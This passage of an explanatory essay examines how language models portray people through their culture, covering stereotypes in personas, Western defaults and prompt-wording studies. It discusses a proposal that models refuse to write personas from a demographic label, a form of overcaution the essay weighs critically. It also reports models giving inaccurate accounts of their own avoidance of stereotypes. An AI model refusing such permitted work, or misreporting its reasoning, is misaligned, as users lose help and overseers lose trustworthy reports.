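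Much of the evidence on how people react to positive stereotypes about their group comes from Asian Americans. Sapna Cheryan's laboratory at the University of Washington reports that they respond badly, both emotionally and towards the speaker, when White Americans tell them things like "Asians are good at math". One reason may be that the praise suggests the speaker also holds negative stereotypes about the group. The encyclopedia entry *Positive stereotype* describes research in which Asian men who heard a positive stereotype about their race were more likely to think the speaker also held negative ones about Asians, such as being bad at driving. Those who heard one about their gender were more likely to suspect negative stereotypes about men, such as being aggressive.

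The men's suspicions matched the category the speaker had mentioned, which suggests they weren't just annoyed in general. By the same logic, an Egyptian man whom a chatbot praises for his people's hospitality might wonder what else it associates with Egyptians. But he might not, since people can judge a program's motives differently from a person's. Cheryan's laboratory adds that positive stereotypes can be more harmful in American settings than in Asian ones, so a woman in Cairo may not respond as an Egyptian American would.

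Positive stereotypes can also affect people's opportunities. Kay and colleagues list earlier findings that these stereotypes can hurt people's performance in the area being praised, expose them to unfairly high expectations, and make others more likely to steer them into certain careers. GPT-3.5's tendency to suggest translation jobs to Latinos resembles this steering. The assumption that Latinos are bilingual is flattering, but it doesn't help a Latino man who speaks only English and wants to be an engineer.

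### Surveys, products, classrooms and advice

A portrayal can do harm without changing anyone's beliefs if an organisation acts on it directly. For example, an organisation might use a simulated survey, in which a model answers questions in place of real people. Suppose 55 of 100 Latino parents in a school district would put Spanish classes first, 30 would choose smaller classes and 15 would choose sport. A model that always gives the most typical answer would produce 100 votes for Spanish. It would be right about the most popular choice, but the district would not know that 45 parents had other priorities.

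Lutz and colleagues observed such uniform answers in their survey tests. The harm to the 45 parents is inferred and depends on whether the district also asks real people.

Design personas, the invented customers that companies use to plan products, carry a similar risk. Designers traditionally based them on interviews and fieldwork, which take time and money. A bank that uses a language model to generate its Latino personas instead might get several versions of a woman who sends money to her grandmother in Mexico. The bank would then build a good tool for sending money abroad and might overlook a Latino customer who wants help with a mortgage in Denver. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues warn against using such personas as stand-ins for real people in areas such as healthcare, education and policy.

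The researchers call the overall pattern "algorithmic othering", where othering means portraying people as fundamentally different from an assumed "us". They also name several harms, including exoticism, erasure (here, reducing a group to a one-dimensional picture) and benevolent bias (bias in a kindly tone). They compared texts and did not follow anyone who used them, so the study shows that the personas misrepresent people but not that a product or policy based on the personas left anyone worse off.

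School materials deserve particular attention because children seem more likely than adults to essentialise a group after hearing generics about culture. A worksheet sentence such as "Latino families love music" is closer to the sentences in the Zarpie experiments than a persona is. Rhodes and colleagues also cite a study in which American parents who made more generic remarks about race had children with more racial bias, even though most of the remarks were about discrimination. The study doesn't prove that the remarks caused the bias. Most research on generics and essentialism has also involved American children from the racial majority and better-off families. Any claim that model-written worksheets have the same effect is an inference from this research.

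Advice affects the user most directly. The differences that Weeber and colleagues found between groups are not always harms, and the researchers didn't examine whether the models assumed that users were religious or had family duties.

Such an assumption would do the most damage when someone needs advice about a serious matter. Suppose an Iranian man asks a chatbot how to cope with depression, and it suggests that he lean on his faith and his parents. The advice may help if he is devout and close to them. But if he left Iran because he gave up his religion, and his parents no longer speak to him, it is useless and may keep him from looking for a therapist. An accountant called María who asks whether to take a job in another city could get a long answer about leaving her relatives when she wanted to know whether the salary would cover the rent.

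## When does a portrayal need culture?

A portrayal that avoids the cultural frame should still include culture when it matters to the person. A biography of a Lebanese nun that never mentioned her faith would omit what she has built her life around, and a Mexican American accountant who is raising her children in Spanish may care more about that than about her job.

### The case for recognition

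In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that failing to acknowledge people's identities can injure them, because nobody works out who they are alone. We learn the words we use to describe ourselves from other people, and we keep defining ourselves in dialogue with what they see in us, or in struggle against it. If a society keeps showing people a demeaning picture of themselves, they may come to believe it. Taylor therefore calls recognition a "vital human need" and not just a courtesy.

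Leaving a culture out can also demean people. Taylor describes campaigns to change reading lists that consist almost entirely of European men. The campaigners' main complaint is that such lists make women and students from other cultures feel that only European men are creative. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that never includes Ramadan in a list of family celebrations could leave a Muslim child feeling that her family's celebrations don't count.

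But Taylor's argument doesn't support the cultural frame. He also counts a "confining" or "reduced" picture as misrecognition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the harm to one-sided depictions as well as negative ones. Taylor traces the modern idea of identity to the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who thought that each person, as well as each people, has an original way of being human. A persona made up only of heritage leaves out a Latina's own way of being and shows only the one her people supposedly share.

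Taylor also thinks we can respect a culture without praising it. He argues that we should approach any long-lived culture expecting to find something valuable in it, but judge it only after studying it. He calls giving a favourable verdict on demand "breathtaking condescension". Saying that a Middle Eastern woman has a "rich heritage" before knowing which heritage she has is uncomfortably close to that kind of praise.

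### Who decides what the culture is?

Recognising a culture is harder if its members disagree about it. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, the philosopher Uma Narayan (1998) compares essentialism about culture with essentialism about gender. Feminists trying to avoid generalisations about "all women" sometimes made equally sweeping ones about "Indian women" or "Muslim women" instead. These sounded more respectful of difference but still treated millions of people with different values and politics as one type.

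In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod objects to placing "neat cultural icons" such as the Muslim woman over messy history and politics. Veiling, for example, has many meanings in the Muslim world. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, her later book on the subject describes how the lives of women she knows in Upper Egypt differ greatly from the way people imagine them in debates about rights.

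A focus on culture can also lead people to overlook other explanations. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, the legal scholar Leti Volpp argues that people who treat minority women as victims of their cultures overlook the other forces in those women's lives and the women's own choices. The political theorist Anne Phillips defends multicultural policies in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), but argues that these policies shouldn't treat people as if culture determined what they do.

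Tests meant to make models less Western show how easily this happens. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, examines a benchmark of more than 8,000 true-or-false statements, written by an OpenAI model, that developers have used to check whether models fit "the Arabic culture". The benchmark marks as "false" the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés in Arabic culture, although mixed tables are ordinary in much of Beirut or Cairo. It also marks as "true" the statement that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity, despite the millions of Arab Christians. In a separate set of questions, the right answer for what a man should wear to a family gathering is a jellabiya (a long robe) and a headdress, which Keleg points out suits some Gulf countries but not others.

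Arabic speakers don't agree on who is an Arab. Keleg notes that the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia article on Arabs links them to the Gulf and the Levant and excludes Egypt, while the Moroccan Arabic article leans towards a single Arab culture. A model that learned to answer the café question correctly would reflect one version of Arab culture and leave out the Arabs who reject it.

The critics therefore object less to culture than to outsiders deciding what it consists of. Mentioning a woman's faith in her biography is recognition in Taylor's sense if she has said that it matters to her, but it is a guess if a model adds it because she is Egyptian.

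### Models that default to the West

Models can also ignore culture when the context calls for a culturally specific answer. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models that could write or process Arabic, including GPT-4 and several trained only on Arabic. The title comes from one of the failures they found, where models completed Arabic sentences that mentioned Islamic prayer with alcoholic drinks.

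The researchers took sentences from social media, removed a name, dish, drink or other cultural item, and compared how likely each model thought various Arab and Western replacements were. For a sentence $t$, with $N$ Arab items $a_i$ and $M$ Western items $b_j$, the bias score is

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\bigl[P(b_j\mid t)>P(a_i\mid t)\bigr]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the model prefers the Western item and 0 if it doesn't. With 50 items of each kind there are 2,500 pairs, so a model that preferred the Western item in 1,000 of them would score 40%.

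In sentences that clearly referred to Arab culture, a good model should score close to 0%. Most models scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as in sentences with no cultural context. Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western items, but a model choosing at random would score 50%. The result is better evidence that the context had little effect on the models' choices than that the models strongly favoured Western items.

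Training on Arabic text wasn't enough to prevent this, perhaps because much of that text is about the West. Of the six collections of Arabic text the researchers compared, Wikipedia leaned most towards Western items, and local news and tweets leaned least.

These models are old, but Urman and colleagues' results for image prompts suggest that more recent systems still treat the US as the default.

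A model's Western default can also affect what people write themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

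With the suggestions, Indian and American essays became more alike. A classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5%, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. Since the emails weren't about food or festivals, the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Each group's writing moved towards the other's unaided style, but the Americans' moved only about half as far as the Indians'.

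The evidence that people changed their choices is weaker. Three of the 36 Indians who received suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, and the share who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same (13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without). Sushi also isn't Western, though it may be a typical favourite in the American writing that models learn from.

### Leaving a culture out and oversimplifying it

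In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of erasure. Omission leaves a culture out, and simplification reduces it to a one-dimensional picture. They studied each with an older Google model.

PaLM wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, including Cairo, Tehran, Bogotá and Mexico City, for a study of simplification. In late 2022, raters marked which themes each description covered. Eight of the ten cities that the model most often described in cultural terms were in the West, and nine of the ten it least often described that way were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities it most often described in economic terms were also in Africa or Asia.

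This looks like the reverse of the cultural frame, in which models describe Middle Eastern people through their culture and White people through their jobs. Part of the explanation is that the raters looked for culture in art, architecture, museums and language, whereas the personas often mention faith, food and grandmothers. A model could associate Paris with museums and Egyptians with tradition without contradiction, and both associations would fit the old picture of a civilised West and a traditional East.

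Raters found culture slightly more often than economics in the descriptions of African cities (21.4% versus 20.0%). But one of the five prompts explicitly asked about the city's culture, and that prompt could account for nearly all of the 21.4%.

For omission, Qadri and colleagues asked PaLM 2 which city to visit, mentioning interests such as art, history or a spiritual journey. The table shows how many of the 280 answers named a city in each region, and how much of the region's total went to its most popular city:

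| Region | Answers naming a city there | Most popular city |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | Paris (94%) |
| Central America, including Mexico | 12.1% | Mexico City (91%) |
| Western Asia | 7.5% | Jerusalem (79%) |
| South America | 4.3% | Buenos Aires (42%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | Marrakech (60%) |
| Caribbean | 0% | none |

Models can omit and simplify at the same time. South Asian cities rarely appeared except in answers about spiritual journeys, so a traveller interested in art would hardly hear of them.

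It is less clear what the right numbers would be. Rome is a sensible answer for someone who likes history, and equal shares for every region would be arbitrary. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that studies of erasure rarely describe the better output they have in mind. In their definition, erasure is the de-emphasis of something compared with a better alternative, and researchers have to specify six things to establish it. For a biography of a Latina accountant, they could be:

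- **Target:** her professional achievements.
- **Object of analysis:** the biography that the model wrote.
- **Base knowledge:** the CV that the user supplied, which the biography should reflect.
- **Background conditions:** the history of portraying Latinas as colourful and family-minded instead of competent.
- **Alternative:** a biography that gives her achievements the space they have in the CV.
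- **De-emphasis:** three sentences about heritage that push her achievements into a subordinate clause.

The biography in this example leaves nothing out. But Liu and colleagues count extra emphasis on other information as a form of erasure, so a text full of culture can erase a person's work even if it omits nothing. They also suggest that a single output is sometimes enough to establish erasure. Here, a reader could check the biography against the CV.

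### How one model can do both

The same model can leave a culture out when it has no cue and reduce people to that culture when it has one. GPT-4o did both in the writing experiment. It suggested pizza and Christmas at first, then switched to Indian suggestions once the writer typed something Indian. But the essays it helped with were often generic. One Indian participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote of family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Participants with suggestions also tended to describe biryani as "rich" and "aromatic", and they left out its regional styles and side dishes.

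Naous and colleagues found a similar combination in Arabic. Models that did not adjust to Arab contexts when filling in blanks were still affected by Arab names when writing stories, often describing the characters as "born into a poor and modest family".

The same training text could produce both results. Suppose a model learns about breakfast from 1,000 texts, 50 of them by Egyptians. Thirty of the Egyptians eat stewed fava beans and 20 eat cereal, and nobody else mentions the beans. Ten of the bean-eaters call their meal an "Egyptian breakfast", but none of the cereal-eaters do, because cereal doesn't seem Egyptian to them.

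If a user asks about breakfast in general, the model will rarely suggest the beans, because they appear in 3% of the relevant texts. But they appear in all ten texts that use the phrase "Egyptian breakfast". The true figure for these Egyptians is 60%, so adding the word "Egyptian" to the request corrects the omission but makes their breakfasts seem more uniform than they are.

A clear cue does not always help, however. Models still suggested alcohol when given Arabic sentences about prayer.

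### Three questions for a particular request

Whether an answer should mention culture depends on the request, and three questions can help to decide:

1. Did the user, or the person described, raise it?
2. Does the task need it?
3. Would the model give the same kind of detail about someone from an unmarked group?

Culture belongs in an answer if someone raised it or the task needs it. Comparing the answer with one about an unmarked group helps in judging how much to include, but it can't detect a Western default. A model that suggests Christmas presents to everyone treats Muslims and Christians alike but still leaves Muslims out, so it also helps to check whose customs the standard answer follows.

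A firm asks for an 80-word biography of a Latina accountant for its website and supplies her CV, which lists eight years of auditing, fluent Spanish and a term as treasurer of a Latino accountants' association. The biography would be worse without the language and the association, because she chose to list them and clients may want to know that she speaks Spanish. Nothing in the CV or the task calls for a detail about her grandmother's cooking, and the model shouldn't invent one if it wouldn't do the same for a White auditor.

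A user called María who asks what to cook on Saturday hasn't raised culture, since a name alone is a poor guide to what someone eats. If she asks how to make mole the way her grandmother in Oaxaca did, she has raised it, and the task depends on it. The answer should explain which chillies to use and how to toast them, rather than suggest a jar of sauce. It doesn't need a paragraph on how much Mexicans value family, just as a recipe for Yorkshire pudding doesn't need one on how much the English do.

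A user wants help writing to a colleague, Omar, whose father has died. Religion can matter a lot in such a letter, and a mistake could hurt. If the user says that the funeral was at Omar's mosque and that his faith is a comfort to him, the model could offer the words many Muslims use, "We belong to God, and to Him we return." If the model knows only Omar's name, it can't tell whether he is devout, secular or Christian. It wouldn't assure a colleague called Tom that his father is with Jesus without knowing what Tom believes, so it should ask the user about Omar's beliefs too, or leave religion out. If the user doesn't know, the letter could recall something Omar once said about his father.

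## What reduces the cultural frame?

The best evidence concerns the wording of the prompt. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 earlier studies that used personas and sorted the prompts by how they assigned the role and how they signalled the group. They then combined three options for each. These are the nine resulting types of prompt, in one wording each, for a Hispanic woman:

| | Label | Category and value | Surname |
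|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | You are a Hispanic woman. | You are a person of race/ethnicity "Hispanic" and gender "female". | You are a person named Ms. Garcia. |
| Third person | Think of a Hispanic woman. | Think of a person of race/ethnicity "Hispanic" and gender "female". | Think of a person named Ms. Garcia. |
| Interview | She has already answered "I am a woman" and "I am Hispanic". | She has already answered "I identify as 'female'" and "I consider myself to be 'Hispanic'". | She has already given her name as Ms. Garcia. |

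Each prompt ended by asking how the person would describe herself, or for her social media bio. Surnames and interviews gave the fewest marked words in the self-descriptions of all five models. The next table shows the average change in the number of marked words across both tasks, after allowing for the persona's ethnicity and gender. It compares surnames and categories with plain labels, and interviews with direct prompts:

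| Model | Surname | Category and value | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −6.3 | −11.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −2.9 | −3.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −5.1 | −15.3 |

These are large changes. For Llama 3.3, the same analysis predicts about 31 marked words in a set of self-descriptions of Hispanic women when the prompt is "You are a Hispanic woman", about 17 when the prompt uses a surname, and about 20 when it uses an interview format. Asking the model to "think of" the woman made no consistent difference.

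Surnames and interviews also lowered the share of non-White personas that used words such as "heritage" and "culture", and the share of Middle Eastern personas that used religious words such as "faith".

Of the 44 reviewed studies that described personas in ordinary language, 30 used direct prompts and 26 used plain labels, but only four used interviews and only four used names. Much of what we know about personas therefore comes from the kinds of prompt that bring out the most stereotypes.

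### Differences between groups

A prompt could reduce marked words on average and still leave some groups with far more than others. To check for this, Lutz and colleagues counted the marked words for each of the 15 groups and calculated the standard deviation, which measures how far the counts typically are from their average. They did this for every combination of prompt type, task and wording, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of the prompt changed the standard deviation.

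For Llama 3.3, the baseline spread was 8.0 words for social media bios written from direct prompts with a plain label. Surnames lowered the spread by 5.9 words and interviews by 5.3. Self-descriptions added 6.3 words, which makes their spread 14.3, or 8.4 with a surname and 9.0 in an interview.

The two reductions can't be added together. For bios, that would give a spread of 8.0 − 5.9 − 5.3 = −3.2 words, and a standard deviation can't be negative. This happens because the regression estimates one average effect for surnames and another for interviews, with no term for how they interact. If a surname already removes most of the differences between groups, an interview has little left to remove. For bios in both OLMo models, even the estimated reduction from surnames alone is too large, slightly exceeding the baseline.

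The spread can also shrink without any drop in stereotyping. If every group had 20 marked words, the spread would be zero even if all 20 were stereotypes. In this study the counts fell as well, so the spread did not shrink just because White personas got worse.

### Less stereotyping or a weaker signal?

A surname might reduce the cultural frame only because the model is less likely to treat Ms. Garcia as Hispanic than someone the prompt labels Hispanic. That would be fine for a user who wants help with a work email, but less useful to a novelist who wants a Latina character, because the model might write a character who isn't Latina.

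The interview results are harder to explain this way, because the interviewee states her ethnicity outright. The format with a category and value also states ethnicity outright, yet it greatly changed which language the model used. The larger OLMo almost never answered in English when the prompt told it to think of "a Hispanic woman", but only 2.3% of its self-descriptions were in another language when the prompt gave the same facts as a category and value.

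Interviews significantly improved the match between the models' survey answers and the group's real opinions in four of the five models. This suggests that interviews do more than weaken the signal, which might have made the match worse. In the smaller OLMo, the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell from 0.14 with a direct label to 0.12 in an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Surnames did not significantly worsen the match in four models.

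This evidence is limited because the improvement is small and the survey data had no Middle Eastern category. Different groups' opinions also overlap, so a model that ignored ethnicity could still do fairly well.

Interviews made models more likely to refuse or to answer as an AI assistant, and Gemma did so every time for some combinations of group and prompt. The researchers removed these answers. Some of Gemma's apparent improvement may come from the missing answers, since differences are harder to detect with fewer texts. Missing answers can't explain the results for Llama 3.3 or the OLMo models, which gave such answers at most 2.4% of the time. In the smaller Llama, interviews with a plain label increased the share of Hispanic self-descriptions that weren't in English from 8.3% to 12.6%.

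A more basic problem with surnames is that they can signal the wrong group. The ten Middle Eastern surnames in the study came from lists for Turkey, Iran and Saudi Arabia. They include Khan, which is far more common in Pakistan and India, but no typically Lebanese Christian or Israeli Jewish name. Garcia is also a common surname in the Philippines. Lutz and colleagues call names potentially useful but "ethically fraught", and recommend the interview format to people who design persona prompts.

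### Telling a model to avoid stereotypes

A simpler approach is to tell the model not to stereotype. Aizaz and Nguyen tested this on their short profiles of Palestinians and Israelis by adding an instruction to be careful to avoid harmful assumptions or stereotypes. The instruction changed the profiles from all five models, but not in a consistent direction.

The instruction reduced the share of people GPT-4.1 made male from 76% to 45%, which is closer to an even split. But without the instruction, Llama made only about 38% of them male, and Qwen about 10%. The instruction replaced most of these men with women or nonbinary people, so both models moved further from an even split.

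The instruction changed jobs least where the stereotype was strongest. When the prompt mentioned the war in Gaza, Gemini still described some Palestinians as water carriers and Qwen some as scavengers, though many other profiles became students. When the prompt didn't mention the war, the instruction produced more Palestinian professors and software engineers.

"Student" is a safe but uninformative answer, and efforts to reduce the cultural frame could produce similarly generic descriptions. A model told to avoid stereotypes might drop the Latina accountant's tamales and describe her only as kind and hard-working.

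The researchers also asked the models to explain their choices. With the instruction, words related to bias and diversity became more common in every model's explanations, by 11% to 23%. An analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that identifies interpretable features in text, also found more signs of caution and harm avoidance. Explanations written after a choice could be mere justification, but the reasoning Gemini and Qwen produced before answering showed a similar pattern.

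A model's statement that it avoided stereotypes is poor evidence that it did, as one published pair of answers shows. Without the instruction, Gemma described a bright-eyed, petite, middle-class ten-year-old student from Jerusalem and explained that it had avoided stereotypes as far as possible. With the instruction, it described a bright-eyed, energetic, middle-class nine-year-old student from Haifa and gave much the same explanation.

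The study measured jobs, class, gender and looks, so it doesn't show how the instruction would affect portrayals of heritage or faith. It does show that an instruction can change how a model discusses fairness much more reliably than it changes the people the model describes.

### Why the opposite of a stereotype can keep it in view

A model could also respond to such an instruction by writing the opposite of the stereotype. The "independent" Middle Eastern women in GPT-3.5's personas may be an example, if Cheng and colleagues are right that efforts to reduce bias produced them. "Leader" and "powerful", which were marked words only for Black people in those personas, fit the same pattern.

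Describing Middle Eastern women in particular as independent suggests that they usually aren't, even to a reader who had never thought so. "Modernity", which Lutz and colleagues found among the marked words for Middle Eastern women, can have a similar effect. Writing that a woman balances tradition and modernity suggests that the two conflict in her life.

A portrait can still show her independence without comparing her with other Middle Eastern women, as in "She moved the firm to new payroll software over her manager's objections." That sentence would sound natural about a White accountant, but "she is an independent White woman who makes her own decisions" would sound odd.

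### Details, human checks and refusals

Users can also give the model more facts about the person. In the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, when the models received a full profile, their most distinctive words for Hispanic personas no longer included food but still included "abuela" and "roots". One reason may be that most of the added facts were demographic. In the published answers for the Black engineering manager, the persona wrote about jazz and the spirit of her ancestors when the prompt added her age, and about quilting and cultural heritage when it also added her gender. Engineering appeared only when the prompt included her job.

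None of the prompts included the details that made the woman's own answer distinctive, such as her five children and her work as a patient advocate. Such details might displace the cultural themes more effectively than another category would, but the study didn't test this. A company that needs a hundred invented customers could try something similar by drawing their jobs, hobbies and worries from real survey data before asking a model to write the profiles.

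Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also recommend checking personas against human-written texts and having members of the group review them. They present both as proposals, though their study shows how the first could work. A developer could collect self-descriptions, compare their words with the model's and investigate any theme that the model overuses. Collecting the texts need not cost much, since the researchers paid 141 people $5 each, or about $700 in total. It is harder to ensure that people write the texts themselves. Some answers still looked AI-written even though the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A developer could also use this comparison only to find patterns across many texts, such as too many mentions of grandmothers, and not to decide whether a particular persona should have one.

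Human reviewers can judge a single text, but the choice of reviewers matters. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schuller and colleagues in which people found model-written personas comparable in quality to those by human experts. Reviewers who don't know the group may therefore miss problems. They also cite a study by Shin and colleagues in which people and models working together produced more representative personas. The Indian readers who found mistakes in stories about their own towns are further evidence that local knowledge helps. But members of a group disagree about their culture, so three Mexican American reviewers can't settle whether a portrait of a Uruguayan is fair.

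More drastically, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model should recognise that it can't write a persona from a demographic label without relying on stereotypes, and decline to write one. Declining would prevent the cultural frame in those texts, but a novelist who asked for a character wouldn't get one. A model that refused to describe a Latina but described a White woman would also be treating Latinas as a special case again. This is a realistic risk, because Gemma's refusals and other breaks from its role varied widely between groups in Lutz and colleagues' study. It might be better for a model to respond to a bare label by asking the user what the character does and wants, whatever group the label names.

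Developers can also change the model itself through further training or through steering, which adjusts the model's internal calculations while it writes. Aizaz and Nguyen cite research from 2024 and 2025 that uses steering for safety and fairness. A fall in marked words would not be enough to show that such a method works on the cultural frame, because a model that never mentioned heritage would also score well. The model would still have to answer well when someone asks how her grandmother in Oaxaca made mole.

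### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, the new version includes a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and other context. Under these rules, a model shouldn't use a fact about someone merely because it's available, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

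These rules apply well to names. If a user says her name is María, it is only an inference that she wants Mexican food. If an Iranian man asks for help with depression, his religion is both unclear and sensitive, so the model should ask about it before recommending prayer.

The rules are less clear about small, harmless-looking guesses. The previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) let contextual cues, background knowledge and a user's history override the weakest kind of default. The new version still allows such defaults to be overridden implicitly, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A name is a contextual cue, but KIberblick notes that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, so María should get a Thai recipe if she asks for one. That rule doesn't determine what she should get if she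 asks only for dinner ideas.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't help with difficult cases. The two that KIberblick describes are fairly clear-cut. In one, an automatic bill-paying agent checks with the user when the bank details change. In the other, a model keeps a user's pregnancy out of a message to her colleagues.

Mowshowitz also summarises the advice on context as using it silently or naturally when possible. This could make a wrong guess hard to notice, since María may not realise that her name led to the tacos. The new rules require a model to answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly, but models may not be able to. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, the origins that models gave for Hispanic names often didn't match the assumptions in their advice.

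These rules about context also concern users, so they offer little guidance on portraying an invented Latina accountant, whom the model can't ask questions. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more than rules, according to Mowshowitz. With either approach, developers can find out whether a model uses the cultural frame only by testing what it writes. A developer could ask each new model for several hundred descriptions of Latino, Middle Eastern and White people, using both direct and interview prompts. The developer could then publish how many descriptions mention heritage, how many mention it before anything individual, and how many use it to explain what the person does.
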